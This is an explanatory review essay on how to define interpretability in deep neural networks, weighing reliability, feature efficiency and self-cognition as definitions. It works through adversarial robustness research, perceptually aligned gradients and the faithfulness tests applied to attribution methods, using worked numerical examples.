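# What makes a deep neural network interpretable: reliability, feature efficiency and self-cognition as definitions

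## What is being defined, and three answers

In artificial intelligence research, interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. It comes up most often with deep neural networks, the programs behind current image recognition, translation and chatbots, because an automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces the rules they follow, in the form of a very large set of numbers. Doctors, regulators and engineers all want interpretable networks, but for different reasons, and researchers disagree about which property of a network would satisfy these groups.

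Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, and concluded that it covers several distinct ideas. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still found no agreed definition, and quoted Murphy's claim that a universal mathematical one will never exist. The criteria remain in dispute. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability work by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside the field.

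*Interpretability for reliable, efficient, and self-cognitive DNNs* (Kang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a review in the journal *Neurocomputing*, looks at deep neural networks (DNNs) from three perspectives: whether a network is reliable, whether it uses its features efficiently, and whether it has some grasp of its own state. It is an open question whether these define interpretability or are just good qualities that an interpretable network may lack. Answering this requires knowing what there is to understand in a network.

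### From input to output

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. For a photograph, these are the brightness values of the pixels. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

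Take a neuron with two incoming numbers, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.3. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the neuron passes on 0.5. If they are 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.5, and the neuron passes on zero. For a whole layer the same arithmetic fits in one line:

a = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases, f is the simple function, and a is the outgoing list, whose entries are the layer's activations. The next layer takes a as its x. A deep network has many layers. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives each possible label a score, and the network predicts the label with the highest score.

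Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, compares the network's predictions with the right answers on many examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and there are a great many of them. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that is tiny by present standards, has 62 million parameters (weights and biases), according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020).

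A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations by which the layer encodes it. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, such as "has stripes". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so a feature can involve several neurons. This definition is now common among researchers who study the inside of networks. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A photograph with the representation (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) scores 0.54 + 0 + 0.56 = 1.10 for stripes, and one with the representation (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.20. Someone who watched only one neuron at a time would miss how the first and third jointly determine the score. *Unboxing the Black Box* also requires features to be properties that a person can interpret. It is safer to drop that requirement when defining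 interpretability, because whether people can recognise the properties a network uses is the question.

### Why the numbers are not enough

Someone who has all of a deep neural network's weights can recompute every step from pixels to label, but usually still cannot say why the network labeled a photograph a zebra.

The tables of weights are hard to read partly because a number's position in them carries no meaning. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the tables change but the network gives exactly the same outputs. A representation can also hold a great deal of information in a form that nobody can read. Lipton describes an experiment in which Mahendran and Vedaldi took the activations that a picture produced at the sixth level of AlexNet, then adjusted a random image, pixel by pixel, until it produced similar activations. They recovered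 the original picture with high fidelity, although no one would have found it by looking at the activations themselves.

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) concludes from cases like this that neural networks are already explainable, but that the explanations can be hard to understand. On one classic account, explaining an event means validly deducing it from premises that include at least one law or something like a law. If one of those laws is replaced with a hundred smaller ones that jointly entail it, the deduction is harder to follow but still valid. By the same reasoning, a complete record of a network's arithmetic explains its output, even if the record is too long and complex to understand easily. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as what people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one.

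This leaves open what the more understandable account should describe. It could cover only behaviour, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that the function from inputs to outputs is a sufficient description of what a language model does, but holds that interpretability requires understanding the process that computes it. Much of the argument over the three definitions depends on this choice between behaviour and process.

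### The model, the explanation and the user

Researchers apply the word "interpretable" to three different things, often without saying which they mean. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* notes that papers use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably, although the words mean different things in the technical and social sciences.

The word sometimes describes a property of the model itself, called built-in interpretability. A decision tree with a handful of branches is interpretable because anyone can follow them. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* gives shallow trees and sparse linear models (weighted sums of a few inputs) as examples, since neither needs a separate tool to explain it. For this reason, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call interpretability a passive characteristic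 of a model and reserve "explainability" for steps taken to make its workings clear. Designers can also try to make a deep network interpretable in this way when they build or train it, for instance by adding a penalty that pushes it towards tree-like decisions.

In other papers, "interpretable" describes a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards without changing the network. One example is a coloured map of the pixels that mattered most to the prediction. Such an explanation can be easy to read but wrong. Lipton cites a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learns to act and another learns to describe the first one's strategy in words. The second model is rewarded for descriptions that resemble those of human players, so its descriptions may sound plausible even if they don't match what the acting model does. Faithfulness is the degree to which an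 explanation describes what the network computes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) names the lack of faithfulness in post-hoc explanations as a main reason for the interest in built-in methods.

Interpretability can also mean a relation between a model and a person. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argue that whether an explanation has made anything clear depends entirely on its audience, and they include the audience in their definition of explainability. A radiologist may learn a lot from a map of pixels on a chest X-ray, while the patient learns nothing from the same map. Some recent work gives formal definitions that are relative to the user.

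### Two earlier definitions

Lipton criticized the word, but he also distinguished explanations given after the fact from transparency, by which he means some understanding of the mechanism. He divided transparency according to what a person understands.

A model has *simulatability* if a person can work through its whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. This favours small models of any type. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so none of these types is inherently interpretable. He also notes that a large tree may need only a short calculation for any one input, so a model can be quick to follow even when it is too large to hold in mind.

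*Decomposability* instead requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A node in a decision tree, for example, might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs don't qualify. Even when a model seems decomposable, Lipton advises caution, because the meaning of a weight can depend on what else is in the model. Vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

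*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single solution, even on unseen data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. He adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

The other definition comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines interpretability as the ability to explain or to present something "in understandable terms to a human". The phrase is loose, and most of the paper is about how to test it. The most demanding test has an expert do a real task, such as a doctor making diagnoses with the model's help. A less demanding one gives lay people a simplified task. In forward simulation, for example, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The least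 demanding test involves no people and measures a stand-in such as sparsity, the property of having few active parts. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider stand-ins most appropriate once earlier work, such as experiments with people, has validated them, but they also allow them when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Zhang and colleagues tighten both halves of the definition. Explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or at least supply the pieces for them, and the terms should come from knowledge of the subject: words for text, parts and textures for images, recurring sequence patterns for genes. They count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it may overwhelm a developer. Lipton's simulatability would exclude it. If size alone does not disqualify Linux, it does not disqualify 62 million weights either. Presumably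 Linux is interpretable because programmers wrote it in terms that other programmers know, which is not true of the weights.

### Reliability, feature efficiency and self-cognition

Kang and colleagues draw on four strands of theory. Work on adversarial attack and defence studies how slight, deliberate changes to an input can make a network's prediction wrong, and how to make networks withstand them. Research on feature representations examines which properties of the input the layers encode. Information theory and geometry provide measures of how much a layer retains about the input and how it arranges inputs in activation space. Causal counterfactuals concern what the output would have been if some part of the input or the network had been different.

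The review's title refers to interpretability "for" reliable, efficient and self-cognitive networks, which could mean that these qualities define interpretability or that interpretability helps achieve them. Kang and colleagues name these perspectives in their abstract. The one-sentence criteria below are more precise and are based on research into each requirement, not on the review's wording.

A network that has a property but that nobody understands would count against defining interpretability as that property, and so would a model that people understand but that lacks it. Lipton points out that the usual scores for a model require only its predictions and the right answers, so the demand for interpretability suggests that people want something those scores leave out. If trust meant only confidence that a model performs well, people would trust any sufficiently accurate model and interpretability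 "would serve no purpose". A property that can be measured from predictions and right answers alone therefore looks like another type of performance.

**Reliability.** *A network is interpretable to the degree that its predictions stay right, and the explanations of them stay accurate, under changes that a tester specifies in advance.*

Defining interpretability as reliability faces counterexamples in both directions. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that aircraft collision avoidance needs no explanation because engineers have studied and validated it well enough to rely on it. Conversely, the American credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model because it is interpretable, yet Lipton reports that borrowers can game it. By asking for higher credit limits and keeping their spending the same, they improve their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Doshi-Velez and Kim accordingly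 list reliability and robustness among the other goals that interpretability helps people check. Zhang and colleagues say that interpretability does not make a model more reliable, although it makes failures easier to detect and fix.

The best argument for reliability as a definition is based on forward simulation. If understanding a network means being able to predict its outputs, then a guarantee that the label will not change within a certain range of inputs provides a little understanding. The guarantee would have to let people predict the network's outputs on inputs they have not tried, and do so better than they could from its accuracy figure. The clause about explanations is not enough on its own to define interpretability, because it assumes explanations that someone already understands.

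**Feature efficiency.** *A network is interpretable to the degree that it performs its task with few, distinct features and retains little information that the task does not need.*

A tester has to look inside the network to check feature efficiency, so it passes Lipton's check, which plain accuracy fails. It is also linked to simulatability, since fewer parts make for a shorter calculation. But a network could run on five features that nobody has a word for, and the Linux code shows that a system with an enormous number of parts can still be understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim also point out that it is unclear how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (typical examples to which it compares each new case). Efficiency becomes a definition of interpretability only if a person given the short list of features can say what each one stands for, or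 can work out the output from them. Until someone has shown that with human subjects, efficiency is a proxy for interpretability.

**Self-cognition.** *A network is interpretable to the degree that its reports about itself, such as a confidence figure or a description of how it reached an answer, match an independent measurement of its errors or its computation.*

The term "self-cognition" does not imply consciousness. Something like it is clearly needed, because networks can be confident and wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite images resembling white noise that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. A confidence score that matched the real error rate would be a great improvement, but a tester can check that match using only predictions and correct answers, and the score would not show how the network reached its answer. A description of the network's computation comes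 much closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind, but it must depend on the computation it describes. Human explanations do not reliably meet that requirement. Lipton notes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another, and he cites admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A model can also be interpretable without describing itself, since anyone can read a small decision tree.

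## Reliability of predictions when the input changes slightly

The reliability definition requires a network's predictions to stay correct when the input changes in ways that a tester specifies in advance. Most research has been on image changes too small for a person to notice. Training a network to withstand such changes also alters which features it uses, which is the main reason to think reliability is related to interpretability.

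### Worst-case changes and how to train against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network's prediction wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe finding one as a search for the smallest list of changes r, one for each number in an image x, that makes the network's prediction f(x + r) differ from f(x). They report that such a tiny change exists for virtually any image that a network classifies correctly. Random noise, by contrast, usually has to be very strong before it changes the label.

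Deliberate changes work much better than random ones because their effects add up instead of mostly cancelling out. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a network multiplied each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and added the results, and someone changed every number by 0.009. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the total moves by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.009, or about 2.8. If the signs are random, the total typically moves by about 0.05.

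For small changes to the input, an attacker can treat a deep network as a weighted sum, even though the network is more complicated than that. The weights are given by the input gradient, which measures how fast the output rises as each number in the input rises. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, uses the gradient of the network's error instead. It changes the input by a small step in the direction that increases the error, shrinks the total change if it has become too large, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

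Adversarial training, the standard defence, runs this attack during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the problem as a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and biases, x is an image and y is its correct label. The change to the image is δ, its size is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size allowed. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. E is the average over the images and labels the network is meant to handle, in practice the training set. For each image, the procedure searches for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, then adjusts θ to reduce the average of these losses. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the unaltered images.

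The size of an input change often means its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.009 gives a length of about 0.5, a common choice of ε for that dataset.

The extra search makes training much slower. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) needed 1.2 hours to train a network on CIFAR-10 normally and 9.1 hours with a seven-step attack on every image. A one-step attack cut the time to 2.9 hours, but the network did worse against larger changes.

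### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that fragile networks have learned real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Their definitions cover a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This is broader than defining a feature as a property that a network computes and uses, because it includes functions that no network uses.

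A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which means that high values of the feature tend to go with the label 1 and low values with −1. It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

so that the feature still goes with the right label after an adversary has pushed it the wrong way on every input. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Suppose "furriness" has a usefulness of 0.6, and no allowed change can move it by more than 0.1. Its robust usefulness is at least 0.5. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.4, but if an adversary can always move it by 0.7, it ends up at −0.3 and points to the wrong label.

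Ilyas and colleagues then tried to separate the two types of feature in real datasets. Their first experiment used a network made robust by adversarial training. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's representation of it, in the last layer before the output, nearly matched that of the original. They gave the adjusted image the original's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then mostly come from the random image, so they carry no information about the label. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

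The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, first unaltered and then under attack with two values of ε.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
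| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it correctly classified almost half of the attacked images at the smaller ε. Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network once features had been removed from the data, so the fragility must come at least partly from the data. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps and a different type of attack. Accuracy levelled off at about 48%.

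In their second experiment, they altered each training image by at most ε so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. In one version they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they shifted every label by one place, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

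With random labels, the new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, it got 87.9%. Some of this accuracy might come from robust features that the alterations changed slightly, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Goh that found a small effect of this type. The results with shifted labels are harder to explain this way, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would call a clean photograph of a cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. When a robust network supplied the alterations instead, the new network did learn from the shapes. Its CIFAR-10 score fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

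These results are strong evidence that standard image collections contain patterns too faint for people to see, that these patterns predict the labels of new photographs, and that networks learn them in ordinary training even when visible features are available. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another, since both networks learn similar patterns from similar data.

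The experiments do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built some that do not exploit non-robust features. Whether a feature counts as *non-robust* depends on which changes people chose to consider, and the training data does not mark these features as worse than ears or tails. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether they should be called features, and compares robust and non-robust features across several ways of training, including self-supervised learning, which does not use labels. If a pattern helped only with supervised classification, there would be less reason to consider it a real property of the images.

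If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, an explanation in terms of visible parts leaves out some of what the network uses, and a complete explanation will mean little to a person. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect explanations of such a network to be both faithful and meaningful to humans. They propose to address this by changing how the network is trained.

### Why robust networks have gradients that look meaningful

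Researchers often display the input gradient as an image. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the gradient's large entries mark the pixels that matter most around the current prediction, and that the same gradient gives an attacker the most effective direction for changing that prediction. The image usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but tends to show the outlines of the object for a robust one. Researchers call gradients that show these outlines perceptually aligned.

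Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found perceptually-aligned gradients in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. These gradients are therefore not just a side effect of adversarial training.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a case in which the connection is exact. They define robustness at x as the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Take a classifier that multiplies the input x by a list of weights z, adds up the products, and looks only at whether the sum ⟨x, z⟩ is positive or negative. Its gradient is z, and its robustness is

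|⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos φ|

where φ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For x = (3, 4) and z = (4, 3), the robustness is 24/5 = 4.8. For the same x and z = (12, −5), it is 16/13, or about 1.2. The first gradient points almost the same way as the image and the second does not. In this simple case, being robust and having a gradient that resembles the image are the same thing.

In deep networks, robustness and the gradient's resemblance to the image are linked only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs and MNIST handwritten digits, with an adjustable penalty on large gradients. On ImageNet, the more robust networks had gradients that resembled the images more. On MNIST, the resemblance also grew at first but then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between how robust the prediction for an image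 was and how much its gradient resembled the image. A user who sees a gradient that resembles a photograph therefore can't conclude that the prediction for that photograph is robust. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating resemblance with interpretability. The background of a digit image is zero, so a gradient that correctly marks the absence of a stroke there does not score higher on their measure of resemblance.

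Robust training also changes the representations inside the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took pairs of images and altered one until its representation matched the other's. With an ordinary network, the altered image hardly looked different, so two pictures that looked completely unlike each other had nearly the same representation. With a robust network, the altered image came to look like its target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data. Matching the representation also took a change far larger than the ε used in training.

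Engstrom and colleagues also adjusted images to increase a single number in the representation. In robust networks this produced easily recognisable patterns, and increasing the same number produced the same concept from different starting images. In ordinary networks the resulting pictures were often meaningless. Methods such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's, which recovered a picture from AlexNet's activations, get clearer results by building in assumptions about how the picture should look. Ilyas and colleagues object that such assumptions hide predictive features that an ordinary network uses. Engstrom and colleagues didn't need these assumptions for robust networks. They suggest that training a network to be unaffected by small changes that people ignore makes it rely more on the features that people use.

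Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation for why training against changes in every direction should favour gradients that look like objects. Most possible grids of pixels look like static. The ones that look like photographs lie on or near a much smaller curved surface, called the data manifold. A small change along this surface gives another plausible photograph, while a change that leaves it adds something like noise. A network is robust off the manifold if changes that leave the surface affect its output relatively little.

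Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies along the surface. Let g be the gradient and h the part of it that points off the surface. Random noise of strength σ in every direction changes the output by an average squared amount of about σ²‖g‖², while noise only in off-surface directions changes it by about σ²‖h‖². The off-surface share of the network's sensitivity is therefore ‖h‖²/‖g‖², which also measures how far the gradient strays from the surface. If the part along the surface has length 3 and the part off it has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. If training shrinks the off-surface part to 1, the share falls to 1/10, or 10%.

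Robust training shrinks the off-surface part of the gradient first because doing so doesn't reduce accuracy. Training images lie on the surface, so a network that stopped responding to changes along it could no longer tell a cat from a dog. Srinivas and colleagues support this account with experiments and a proof for linear models, but say they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks. They also distinguish the signal, meaning the parts of an image that carry information about the label, from distractors such as the background. The best possible classifier has a gradient that covers only the signal. When every part of an image is informative, even this gradient will highlight everything, and a user will learn little from it.

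In their CIFAR-10 experiments, gradients were clearest at intermediate levels of robustness, where the networks were still accurate. At lower levels, the networks were accurate but their gradients looked like noise. At higher levels, the networks also became insensitive to changes along the surface, and both accuracy and gradient quality fell. This is a problem for any definition under which more robustness always means more interpretability.

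Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse, whether training a network to have aligned gradients makes it robust. They trained networks only on unaltered images and added a penalty whenever the gradient for a class pointed in a different direction from a target gradient. Some targets were simple, such as the difference between the current image and the average image of the class, while others came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Etmann and colleagues had also suggested rewarding alignment, but noted that their formula would shrink the gradient too, which is known to increase robustness by itself. Ganz and colleagues' penalty largely avoids this problem because it depends only on the gradient's direction.

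The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and, according to Ganz and colleagues, comparable to adversarially trained ones. They did better than adversarial training when data were scarce. Adding the penalty to existing robust training methods improved robustness by up to 2.24% against seen attacks and 5.25% against unseen ones. So alignment seems to improve robustness as well as result from it, at least when training enforces the alignment across a whole dataset.

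These studies test only indirectly whether people understand a network. Etmann and colleagues measure how much a gradient resembles the image, Srinivas and colleagues compare it with the gradients of an image generator, and Ganz and colleagues judge by eye whether following the gradient produces recognisable objects. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation would be a more direct test.

### Robust but still opaque

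Adversarial training changes the values of the weights but not their number. Goodwin and colleagues used the same 50-layer design, with roughly 23 million parameters, for their robust and ordinary networks, and nobody could work through either by hand. A clean gradient might show that the score for "dog" depends on the muzzle, but not what the network computes from the muzzle or what it would do with another dog. Robust accuracy fails Lipton's check, just as plain accuracy does. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues are optimistic about robust networks, but even they consider it unconfirmed that people find them easier to understand.

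The evidence is also limited to image classifiers from 2019 to 2023, so extending it to the much larger vision and language models now in use would be risky. The definition needs revising for text, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that a model's reliability cannot be assessed without first considering its interpretability. Judging reliability requires estimating how wrong the model's predictions could be. Standard methods can handle errors that follow a known statistical distribution, but estimating errors that come from a flawed model or unbalanced data requires further assumptions. Data alone cannot determine which assumptions to make, because infinitely many models fit the same observations and disagree about the next one. Long testing is not enough either.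 Newton's laws passed extensive tests for over two centuries before anyone discovered that they do not always hold.

The assumptions themselves must also be examined, which Scorzato thinks becomes harder as they get more complex. A deep network's predictions depend on its data and architecture, and perhaps also on details of the training algorithm and the random starting weights. He ties interpretability to the simplicity of a model's assumptions and says that reliability can't be plausibly assessed without it. If he is right, a network could be reliable before anyone could know it, so interpretability and reliability cannot be the same property.

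Robust accuracy fits Scorzato's argument quite well. A score at ε = 0.5 is useful only to someone who assumes that the changes to a network's inputs in practice will be of that type and size. Scorzato also rejects the defence that adversarial examples are too rare among natural images to matter, because nobody can describe the space of possible natural images well enough to say how rare they are.

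Some guarantees of reliability don't require anyone to understand the network. Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the predicted label, whatever features the network uses. A defender of the reliability definition can use this to answer Scorzato's argument, because the definition covers only changes that a tester has specified in advance. The answer works within those limits, but Scorzato's argument still applies to every input outside them.

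But if the reply is right, so is the original objection. If a tester can certify a network without understanding it, a certified network can be opaque. The certificate does let a person predict the network's output for a range of inputs, but those inputs all look the same to that person, who would have expected them to get the same label anyway. This leaves a weaker claim, that an image classifier may need to be robust before any faithful explanation of it can make sense to people.

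## Reliability of explanations that score the inputs

The reliability definition also requires explanations of a network's predictions to stay accurate when tested. Most of the research on this concerns attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One example is a coloured map of the pixels in a chest X-ray. The many methods for calculating these scores often disagree.

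### How the main methods calculate a score

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, which can miss an input's contribution where the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's output equals its only input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients fixes this by choosing a baseline b, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from b to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

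score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the levelled-off example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The calculation starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's score is its average change over all possible orders. Ten inputs already have 1,024 combinations of baseline and actual values, so in practice people use SHAP, a family of methods that estimate the values from a sample.

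LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and finds the weighted sum of the input features that best matches the outputs, using each feature's weight as its score.

Grad-CAM works on a layer near the end of an image network, where the activations form a stack of small grids. Each grid shows where in the image one pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If two grids have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their activations are 4 and 1 scores 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8.

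### One function, several explanations

The function f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 at the input (2, 3). The gradient there is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, because a small increase in either input raises the output by that increase times the other input. Another common method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂.

For integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient for x₁ grows evenly from 0 to 3 along the path. Its average is 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The same steps give x₂ a score of 3 × 1 = 3. For Shapley values, we switch the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time. The first switch doesn't change the output because the other input is still zero, and the second adds the full 6. Each input is switched second in half the orders, so each scores 3.

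| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| LIME, with copies spread evenly around the input | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

Depending on the method and baseline, x₁ matters more than x₂, less, or the same amount. All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient and LIME describe what a small change in the inputs would do, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference between this output and the baseline's among the inputs. The output of 6 therefore has no single explanation until someone specifies a question and, for some methods, a baseline.

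One response is to set rules that every attribution should obey. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes two that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. *Sensitivity* requires a non-zero score for an input that differs from the baseline if that difference alone changes the prediction, and a zero score for an input the function does not depend on. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the levelled-off example. *Implementation invariance* requires identical scores for any two networks that always give the same outputs. A method that obeys this rule cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different processes, so it can only describe behaviour.

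Rules don't establish whether an attribution is faithful. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers have measured faithfulness in several non-equivalent ways. Some tests check whether the scores add up correctly, which any complete method passes trivially. Harder tests change the network or the input and measure the effect.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's saliency maps changed when they destroyed what it had learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input.

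The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also stayed the same. These maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network.

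With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a baseline, so part of what a viewer recognises in the map comes from the photograph itself. For example, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline whatever the weights are.

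Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. On handwritten digits, Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as relevant, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. An analyst could easily have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

Passing this test shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights. The pixels it marks may still not be the ones that matter.

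### Removing the pixels with the highest scores

Erasing the marked pixels to check whether they matter might lower accuracy simply because the network has never seen images with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed that this effect is large in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they erased 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, the accuracy of a 50-layer network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53%.

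RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by retraining the network without the pixels that the method scores highest. For every training and test image, it ranks the pixels by score and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains five new networks from random starting weights and measures their accuracy. If the method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall further than when the replaced pixels are chosen at random.

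Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet and to collections of food and bird photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random choice at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did not beat random choice either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

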